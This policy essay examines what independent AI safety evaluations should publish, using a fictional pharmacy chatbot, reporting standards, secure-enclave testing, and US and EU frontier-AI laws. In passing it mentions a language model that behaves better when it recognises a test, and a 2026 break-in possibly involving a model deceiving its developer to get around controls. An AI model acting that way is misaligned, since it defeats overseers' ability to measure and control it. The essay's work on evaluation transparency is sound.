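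> In November 2026, we asked Dosewell version 2 a random sample of 3,000 questions that adults had asked on the pharmacy's website in October. Our pharmacists judged none of the answers dangerous. We are 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of its answers to questions like these are dangerous.

The pharmacy chain or a regulator would then decide whether that was acceptable and state that decision separately. The date and version matter because both the chatbot and its customers can change. The National Academies note that rules for safety-critical systems generally require manufacturers to test and certify a system again after changing it. The old verdict should not carry over to an updated Dosewell without a reason to think the change made no difference.

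An honest evaluator assessing the risk of loss of control in 2026 might have to report which specific warning signs it looked for in a named model and what it found, but decline to say whether the model was safe.

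## What would a published finding have to contain?

An evaluator's verdict, or its refusal to give one, helps the public only if the published finding contains enough information to interpret it. Four tests can separate a meaningful disclosure from an empty one:

1. The evaluator could have published an unfavourable result.
2. A reader can tell whether the finding covers the product in use.
3. Another expert could dispute the finding from the evidence given.
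4. Someone could decide differently because of it.

A good result means little if the developer could have hidden a bad one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one frontier developer tested 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models, and then published the top scorer. Suppose a safety test has a 5 per cent chance of passing an unsafe chatbot by luck. A developer that tested 27 unsafe chatbots would have about a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75), and could publish that pass alone. If evaluators announced each assessment before it started, readers could at least notice when a result never appeared.

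Customers use a particular version of a chatbot, with particular instructions and filters around the model. A March finding about Dosewell may no longer apply in December, after several updates.

If a finding includes the evaluator's questions and the AI system's answers, outside experts can look for gaps in the testing. A children's pharmacist, for example, might point out that the evaluator never asked about doses that depend on a child's weight. If only the verdict is published, an expert who doubts it can only question the evaluator's reputation.

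A finding might change a decision by someone other than a customer. A pharmacy chain might restrict Dosewell to questions about adults, an insurer might charge more to cover it, or the developer might delay a release. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier development. Even a thorough report fails this test if it arrives after everyone has committed to the product.

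### Eleven fields

A finding that passes all four tests needs at least eleven pieces of information. Each one prevents a particular failure:

| Field | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact version and configuration | The developer sends the laboratory a more cautious Dosewell than customers use |
| Date and expiry | The pharmacy chain still advertises a pass from three versions ago |
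| Evaluator and funding | Nobody knows that the laboratory's main donor owns shares in the developer |
| Access given and refused | Readers assume that the laboratory examined records it never saw |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | The laboratory sees the score first and then picks a pass mark just below it |
| Methods | The questions were much easier than the ones customers ask |
| Results with uncertainty | No dangerous answers in 50 questions looks as good as none in 3,000 |
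| What the evaluator did not test | Spanish-speaking customers rely on a test that used only English |
| Recommendations not acted on | A fault that the laboratory reported a year ago is still there |
| Redactions | The developer removes the fact on which the verdict depends |
| Triggers for retesting | Dosewell gains access to medical records and keeps its old pass |

### What existing standards ask for

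Reporting standards already cover much of this list. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a checklist of more than 20 questions for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society.

STREAM is strongest on the test itself. It requires a report to state the exact version of the model tested and which safeguards were active. Disclosing the safeguards matters because developers have sometimes reported results only for models with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once users found a way around them.

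A reader also needs to know how the evaluator built the test. For example, OpenAI converted a multiple-choice test of laboratory procedures to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That was probably an improvement, but outsiders can't compare scores on the two versions unless OpenAI documents the change.

McCaslin and colleagues want a report to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove the report's conclusions wrong, and whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand. A laboratory that chose its limit after seeing the results could give either verdict. Dosewell's original score of 40 dangerous answers in 2,000, for example, passes if the limit is 3 per cent and fails if it is 1 per cent.

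Two more items from the checklist would improve the list of eleven fields: any notable disagreement about what the results mean, and how long the developer allowed for interpreting them before release. The time matters because a developer that releases a model the day after receiving its results can hardly have used them.

But STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could document a poor test perfectly. It is also designed mainly for developers' own reports, and its checklist has no item on who paid the evaluator or what the developer refused to show.

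The AI Evaluator Forum has focused on those questions. Transluce's *Governance* describes the forum's standard, AEF-1, as a checklist for independent third-party evaluations. In the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked for openness about an evaluator's methods, findings, access and terms. They also asked developers to let evaluators explain any disagreements with each other or with company staff.

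Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps. According to this critique, the standard:

- misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers;
- requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer, but does not expressly bar control by one;
- allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

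Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company. The brother gives his sister his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary.

A fuller funding field could expose most of this by listing donors' investments, family ties and job offers. Readers would then know about an evaluator's wish to be invited back, which Bak-Coleman also raises, but disclosure could not remove that conflict.

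Governments are also working on guidance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of public AI testing bodies whose members are nine countries and the European Union, issued its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) to support outside evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute says it is still undecided what evaluators should share, because openness about methods can help other people reproduce a dangerous ability. It is also unclear how flexible a template should be, since evaluations vary so much. One solution would be to fix the headings and let the content vary. A study of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory and a test of Dosewell would both have to describe their methods, though the descriptions would be very different.

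Expiry dates, retesting and unfinished repairs get less attention in these standards. Charnock and colleagues suggest reassessing a developer's internal AI use after a large increase in a model's abilities, access to new tools, changes to monitoring or permissions, a serious incident, or evidence that a safeguard has failed. Only the developer would see many of these events, so such a list is of little use unless the developer also promises to tell the evaluator when one occurs.

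They also want evaluators to list the recommendations a developer has not yet addressed. The developer would publish a reply, with a timetable for the changes it accepts and its reasons for declining the others. Readers could then see which faults the developer is fixing and which it has decided not to fix.

### Four levels of disclosure

Charnock and colleagues compare four amounts of information that the public could receive about an embedded assessment:

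| Level | What the public learns | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that the assessment took place | Developers have least to fear from taking part | No public pressure to fix faults |
| A statement | The developer's name, the purpose and the dates | Assessments do not happen entirely out of sight | People may mistake taking part for passing |
| A summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limits and recommendations | Less work to write and to check for secrets | Outsiders cannot examine the evidence |
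| A detailed report | The same, plus methods, evidence, reasoning and unresolved questions | Outsiders can find gaps and tell firm conclusions from tentative ones | More work, and more risk of exposing secrets or weaknesses |

A summary can pass every test except the one about expert disagreement. Somebody also has to decide what is important enough to include in it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a near miss, which a developer may want to leave out because nobody was harmed, even though it revealed a serious weakness.

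They recommend detailed reports at least once a quarter. Developers' internal systems change quickly, so findings soon go out of date. California already uses three months as the default interval for developers to report to the state on risks from their internal use of AI.

A quarterly report suits evaluators who work continuously inside a frontier developer. Quarterly would be too often for a pharmacy chatbot that changes once a year, and not often enough for a developer that gave its AI agents new permissions every week. An expiry date with triggers for retesting is more adaptable, although a fixed schedule makes a missing report easy to notice.

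### What a developer may remove

Developers have secrets to protect. An evaluator who works in their offices may learn things competitors would value, including how the developers build models and plan research, and less formal knowledge such as how their engineers approach a security problem.

Most of this does not need to appear in a published finding. US patent cases offer a useful comparison. When one side's experts have to examine the other side's source code, they read it on secured computers at the lawyers' offices, where staff log each inspection and nobody takes copies away. This lets the experts form an opinion without giving the code to a competitor.

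Charnock and colleagues propose that, before publishing, an evaluator give the developer a limited time to point out factual errors and ask for the removal of sensitive material. Unfavourable findings would stay in, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected the report's conclusions.

Suppose the laboratory concludes that Dosewell is safe enough because a filter blocks 95 per cent of its dangerous answers. The developer could fairly ask the laboratory to leave out the filter's code, and readers would lose little. If the developer also removed the 95 per cent figure, nobody outside could judge the conclusion, and the laboratory would have to describe that redaction as material.

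Amodei has proposed a similar rule for Anthropic. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, the company could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The commercial category is the most worrying, because almost any bad result could cost the developer sales and so count as commercially sensitive. The rule therefore protects the public only if the ban on removing unfavourable findings takes priority and the evaluator decides which category applies.

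Readers also have to take a judgement about materiality on trust. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for details that are too dangerous to publish. The developer would show those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in its report. This would work for trade secrets too. It adds a second opinion but no public evidence, and the opinion is worth more if the third party does not depend on the developer for future access.

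The risk of lawsuits is harder to deal with. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a US federal court made the bank hand over its security consultant's report. An AI developer may likewise fear that an evaluator's report or notes will be used as evidence against it. While assessments are voluntary, only the conscientious developers that invite evaluators take this risk, so some may refuse evaluators or offer them less access.

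Charnock and colleagues reply that developers will largely have to accept the risk, because the purpose of an assessment is to find things that have gone wrong. They suggest that evaluators reduce it by telling the developer about any legal demand, where the law allows, and asking the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

The risk is partly a benefit to the public. The Raine family's lawyers obtained OpenAI's record of the messages it had flagged, and an evaluator's report could help other families in the same way. The unfairness to careful developers is a better argument for requiring every developer to take part than for keeping the findings secret.

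### Is the tested system the one in use?

A complete finding can still mislead if customers use a different system from the one the evaluator tested. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Audrey Tang (2026) points out that the "Model 4.5" available today might not be the same model tomorrow. Outsiders cannot confirm that the evaluator tested the system they are using, or that the record of the test is complete. Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, has been thinking since then about how the public could replay AI tests. In a recent example Tang gives, SpaceXAI asked for help publishing its recommendation engine, but releasing the model alone would not have shown which system it was.

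Makers of operating systems have a method for this. They can publish a hash for each component, which is a short code computed from the contents of a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different hash, so two copies with the same hash almost certainly have the same contents. Tang proposes three steps for AI models:

1. The developer includes a hash in the name of every version it releases, and makes it possible to replay the version's answers exactly.
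2. The developer runs its safety tests in a sealed computing environment that records every input and output and certifies what ran.
3. A custodian keeps a copy of the released model and makes it public on a schedule agreed in advance, for example once public models are stronger on every risk that the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the hash and the test records.

Outsiders cannot compute the hash themselves until the custodian releases the model. They could replay some of the recorded questions and check for identical answers, which would be good evidence but would cover only those questions. Tang also suggests cryptographic proofs, which could show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model.

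The hash would have to cover more than the model. If Dosewell's developer changed one line of the chatbot's hidden instructions, its advice about children might change even though the model had not. But a hash that covered everything would change whenever the developer corrected a spelling mistake. The finding therefore has to state which changes would cancel the verdict, and it can do so in its triggers for retesting.

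A version of the second step has already had a trial. Google, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and other partners tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with questions that no model had seen before. They used a secure enclave, which is computer hardware that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. Trask and colleagues describe how such a test works:

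1. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running.
2. The developer and the evaluator each compare the hash with the one they expect.
3. The developer uploads its model, and the evaluator uploads its questions.
4. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results.
5. The enclave shuts down.

Neither the developer nor the tester sees the other's secrets. This also makes the test harder to game, because the developer cannot train its next model on questions it has never seen. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that test material had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

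The trial still required a good deal of trust in Google. The company found it too difficult to replace all of its private code with public equivalents, so AVERI could not inspect everything that ran. The test ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the certificate. Trask and colleagues disclose these limits and plan to revisit them. They say the main obstacle is agreeing contracts and reviewing code, since the encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required. Larger models would also need many linked machines.

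An enclave shows what ran during a test, but not what customers receive the following week. To connect the two, the live service would have to run in a similar environment and display the same hash.

Volkswagen's diesel scandal, which McCaslin and colleagues mention as a warning, shows why even a matching hash would not be enough. The cars on the road had the same software as the cars in the emissions tests, but the software detected the tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Comparing hashes would have revealed nothing wrong, and it would not expose a language model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

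### One finding in three versions

Suppose the laboratory assesses Dosewell 3.1 in February 2027. The pharmacy chain could put a badge on the chatbot's page:

> Passed independent review.

It could also publish a paragraph for customers:

> In February 2027, an outside laboratory tested Dosewell 3.1, the chatbot on this page. We paid for the test but could not change the result. Dosewell gave dangerous answers to 6 of 3,000 questions about adults, which met the laboratory's standard. It gave dangerous answers to 9 of 1,000 questions about children, which did not meet the standard. Please ask a pharmacist about medicines for a child. The laboratory tested only questions in English. This result expires on 31 August 2027, or earlier if we make an important change to Dosewell.

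An entry for experts would fill in all eleven fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Dosewell 3.1 with its January instructions, answer filter and product list; a published hash covers all of them |
| Date and expiry | 1 to 19 February 2027; expires 31 August 2027 |
| Evaluator and funding | Flat fee from the pharmacy chain; no other business with the chain or the developer. One pharmacist used to work for the developer and graded no answers |
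| Access | Given: instructions, filter and January's customer questions, without names. Refused: training data, as a trade secret |
| Thresholds | The laboratory registered these on 25 January: the top of the 95 per cent confidence range must be below 0.5 per cent for adults and below 1 per cent for children |
| Methods | Random samples of January's questions. Two pharmacists graded each answer separately and agreed on 97 per cent; a third settled the rest. The grading rules and 500 questions with answers are public |
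| Results: adults | 6 dangerous answers in 3,000, or 0.2 per cent (range 0.07 to 0.44); 60 refusals. Standard met |
| Results: children | 9 dangerous answers in 1,000, or 0.9 per cent (range 0.4 to 1.7); 150 refusals. Standard not met |
| Not tested | Other languages, long conversations, deliberate misuse, Dosewell without its filter |
| Recommendations not acted on | Send all questions about children to a pharmacist. The chain declined because of staff shortages |
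| Redactions | The developer removed the text of the instructions; not material. The laboratory kept 3,500 questions secret for future tests; a university pharmacologist read them and found them no easier than the public ones |
| Triggers for retesting | A new model, new instructions, a new filter, access to medical records, or a report of serious harm |

The three versions score very differently:

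| Test | Badge | Paragraph | Full entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the evaluator have published an unfavourable result? | No way to tell | Yes, and it did | Yes, and it did |
| Does it cover the product in use? | No way to tell | Mostly: it gives the version and an expiry date | Yes, if the live chatbot has the same hash |
| Could another expert dispute it? | No | No | Yes, though most of the questions are secret |
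| Could someone decide differently? | Yes, but perhaps for the worse | Yes: a parent could ask a pharmacist | Yes: another chain could apply a stricter limit |

The badge is accurate about adults, but a parent who sees it could rely on Dosewell for a child's dose, the one use that failed. The paragraph prevents that mistake in about a hundred words. By including a bad result, it also shows readers that the evaluator was able to publish one, which a simple pass does not.

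Only the full entry gives the developer's experts, or its critics, enough detail to dispute the finding. The developer could object that 0.9 per cent is below the 1 per cent limit, so Dosewell should have passed on children too. The laboratory could answer that 1,000 questions are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 1.7 per cent. It would need about 34,000 questions to show with the same confidence that a true rate of 0.9 per cent is below 1 per cent. A critic might ask why Dosewell refused 15 per cent of the questions about children, and what the parents who asked them did next.

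The pharmacy chain could make up for the paragraph's weakness by linking to the full entry. Few customers would follow the link, but a children's hospital or a rival developer might.

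## What do companies and laws already make public?

No law on frontier models yet gives the public a finding as complete as Dosewell's full entry. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor and publish the auditor's report. The auditor will check whether the company followed the law and its own safety plan, but need not test any models. The EU's code of practice has outsiders test the model, but it requires the developer to publish at most a summary. California and New York require neither an audit nor an outside test.

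### System cards and safety frameworks

The public usually learns about outside tests of a frontier model from its system card, which the developer writes. Charnock and colleagues report that by September 2026, most outside evaluators had tested models only through an API, which lets other software send a model questions. Some had received pre-release versions or versions without the usual safeguards.

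Readers can get the evaluator's own account only if the evaluator published it separately, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*. Otherwise they depend on the developer's description of the test. No state law requires a developer to disclose in its system card who paid the evaluator, what access the developer refused or which recommendations it rejected.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and manage the most serious risks. These frameworks contain only loose commitments to outside evaluation. Charnock and colleagues quote the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, both of which provide for external evaluations "as appropriate". In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer could invite no outside evaluators and still argue that it had kept any of these promises.

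In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

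Oversight was especially weak. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Several companies measured their risk against their competitors', which could allow standards to fall across the industry. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification.

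The study scored companies' written promises, so it could not show whether they kept those promises or did more than they had promised. It dates from December 2025, just before California's law took effect. But vague promises matter more now, because states can fine a developer under the new laws for breaking its own framework, and a promise to act "as appropriate" is very hard to break.

### California and New York

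California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises:

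- its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took under its framework.

A system card can serve as the transparency report. The second item is the closest SB 53 comes to the right to know. A developer could arguably satisfy it with a sentence such as "Two outside organisations tested the model before release." A developer would also have to admit if no outsider took part, which is useful. But the law does not require the developer to name the evaluators or publish what they wrote.

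"Catastrophic risk" is also a narrow category. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control. Dosewell could give dangerous advice about children's doses every day without meeting this definition.

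Some information goes only to officials. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the state's public records law. Developers also do not have to publish a transparency report for a model they never release, so the public may know least about a company's most advanced models.

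Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If lives are in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public records law does not cover incident reports either, but from January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

The AI break-ins of 2026 show how much these definitions leave out. Most categories of critical incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in could qualify only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers and the state could reasonably disagree about whether it did. The false murder tip in Philadelphia would almost certainly not qualify.

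According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

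Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without strong outside verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases. This is plausible because the attorney general has to discover violations from documents the developer wrote. SB 53 does protect employees who work on safety incidents if they report violations or serious dangers, so a developer that files a false report risks being exposed. But this depends on an employee being willing to come forward, whereas an auditor would look for problems every year.

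New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version on 27 March 2026, will take effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the same kinds of framework and transparency report, but does not require developers to commission an audit. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, instead of California's 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

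New York also adds an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the Act. The office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. It might therefore be able to make developers publish more about outside assessments without new legislation, although a developer could challenge such a rule as going beyond the Act.

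### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers do not have to publish a framework or start annual audits until 1 January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects the auditor's independence by barring the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and by barring fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have relevant expertise and gets access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict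 note-taking.

The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation;
- recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information examined;
- who took part, and any conflicts of interest they had.

The developer then has 30 days to publish the report on its website, with a high-level summary. This is a large improvement on voluntary assessments, in which a developer can negotiate what evaluators may publish. The developer may redact the report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or when necessary to comply with another law. It must also describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing what was redacted.

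The audit can expose broken promises and poor controls, but its main weakness is that it checks a developer against the developer's own framework, so a weak framework leaves little to check. Suppose a framework promises outside testing "as appropriate", and the company decides that none is appropriate this year. The auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied, even if nobody outside had tested its models.

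The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The ban on financial interests would exclude an auditor who owned shares in the developer, but probably not one who hoped to be hired again the next year. The Act also does not provide for anyone to repeat part of the audit and compare the results.

Another problem is that the developer makes the redactions, and the Act does not require the auditor to say whether they affect the conclusions. Even officials may have trouble checking, because the Act entitles the state's emergency agency and attorney general to see the report "with redactions" but gives them no clear right to an unredacted copy. It does exempt any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests.

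People disagree about whether Illinois will have enough good auditors. Daniel Didech, a state representative who backed the bill, pointed to small specialist firms and international accounting firms in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. But Brundage and colleagues found that the field of outside assessors is tiny. Both can be right, because an accounting firm can check whether a company followed its release procedure more easily than it can judge whether a model is deceptive. The audit's narrow scope makes it easier to carry out but less informative.

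### The EU's outside tests

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale threats to health, safety and fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators presume that companies following the code are complying with the Act. This gives developers a strong incentive to sign the code, and most of the relevant ones have.

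The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists what these evaluators should receive, including access to a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Such an assessment is much closer to an independent finding on safety than an audit of company procedures is.

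The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also defines independence more strictly than Illinois's law. An independent evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions. An evaluator that received half its income from one developer would struggle to meet this definition, even if its fee did not depend on the result.

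Developers can skip the outside assessment if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts. The first exemption makes sense for minor updates, if somebody checks that the models are similar. The second could become important because there are so few evaluators, and it also weakens developers' incentive to help the field grow.

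The public learns much less than the EU's AI Office does. Signatories give the office their frameworks and their reports on each model, but they publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary of a model report must include a high-level description of the risk assessment results, but the rule on publication does not mention the outside evaluators' own reports.

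The code's rules on incidents are broader than California's. A signatory must tell the AI Office within:

- two days about serious disruption to critical infrastructure;
- five days about a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days about a death;
- fifteen days about serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Hugging Face break-in would fit the second category far more easily than it fits SB 53's definition of a critical incident. But these reports also go to officials, not the public.

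Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models to run its own evaluations, and require developers to reduce risks. It can also restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that developers can be fined for supplying incomplete or misleading information, so officials have a stronger check on what developers report than the public does.

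The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Commission's first choice, with formal powers in reserve. This may fix problems faster than a legal dispute would. But if officials persuade a developer to correct a dangerous fault, the public may never learn that the fault existed.

### What the four regimes require

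The table gives the position on 5 December 2026:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of assessment | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks; compliance with the Act's safety rules | Systemic risks |
| Assessor | Developer; outsiders optional | Developer; outsiders optional | Developer for risks; independent auditor for compliance | Developer and independent evaluators, with two exemptions |
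| What the public sees | Framework; summary of risk assessments and outsiders' involvement | Same as California | Same as California, plus the redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
| What only officials see | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Fuller frameworks and model reports; incident reports |
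| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | In use; Commission can enforce the AI Act since August 2026 |

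Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, a delay the table omits.

A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, 500 times the maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. It might regard the state penalties as a minor expense, although a public lawsuit by an attorney general could hurt its reputation more than the fine would.

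A developer subject to both the EU code and Illinois's law would have to let outsiders test its models under the code and publish an outside auditor's report under the law, but that report would not have to include the test results. Illinois could close much of this gap by requiring auditors to include the results of outside model tests. The EU could do so by requiring developers to publish the evaluators' reports, with redactions.

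### Bills and promises

Among US proposals, two bipartisan bills in the House of Representatives come closest to the principle, but neither is law. The Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require outside verification of the most powerful models. Hadfield, who helped develop this approach, described it in the Washington Examiner as a "crash test" of the products rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word.

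Under the bill, licensed private verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The centre would set the acceptable level of risk together with the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it.

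An advantage of this division of labour is that evaluators would measure the risk and the government would decide how much is acceptable. Hadfield concedes that the necessary tests do not exist yet, but argues that licensing verifiers would attract the money and talent to develop them. Her article describes reports to the government but does not mention a duty to publish them. A court case to block a release might reveal a bad finding, but good or borderline findings could stay private.

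The second bill is the FRONTIER Act, the licensing proposal that Freedman and Hadfield support. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI endorsed the bill in September 2026 and describes it as requiring developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Developers could then no longer refuse all scrutiny, but any benefit to the public would depend on what the evaluators could publish.

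A federal law could also replace stronger state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois's Act lets developers comply by following designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as its own.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Rubio-Licht reported that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing setting up a body to test advanced models before release.

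FINRA is a promising model for the right to know because it runs a free public database where investors can look up a broker's disciplinary record. An AI standards body could publish test results in the same way. But brokers have to accept FINRA's authority because federal law backs it, and a government commission oversees its work. An AI body without similar backing would depend on the companies it was meant to judge.

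Elon Musk suggested that developers test each other's models, including those of leading Chinese companies. Rivals have the necessary skill and little reason to be lenient, but they would gain from making a competitor look dangerous and might learn its secrets. They could also agree to go easy on each other. Publishing the evidence would help outsiders spot assessments that are too harsh or too lenient.

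Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed tests, and a requirement that companies fix what the testers find. A public report can put pressure on a developer to fix a fault, but if the fault is dangerous, the developer should be required to fix it.

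Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further than most executives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, which called for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside AI developers, and would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios. That suspicion is reasonable when a leading company helps to write the rules. Published findings would help smaller competitors and critics judge whether the rules improved safety.

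The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is much weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The US, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The phrase "where appropriate" leaves them about as much discretion as the companies' own frameworks do.

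### The free-speech objection

US developers could challenge a disclosure law in court under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Whether the law survived would depend largely on what it required developers to publish.

Courts are most lenient toward laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court held that the state could require the advertisement to mention that they might still owe court costs. Under that ruling, states may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *American Meat Institute v. Department of Agriculture*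 (2014), a federal appeals court applied the same test to labels showing where animals were born, raised and slaughtered, and held that such requirements could serve purposes other than preventing deception.

The Supreme Court showed the limits of this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or cheap state services that included abortion. The Court found the notice probably unconstitutional because it did not concern the centres' own services and because abortion was controversial. But it did not question the legality of requiring long-accepted health and safety warnings or the disclosure of uncontroversial facts about commercial products.

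Requiring developers to announce that an independent evaluator had tested a model, with the date and the version, would probably pass the lenient test. Requiring them to publish the evaluator's verdict is riskier, even if they only have to report accurately what someone else concluded.

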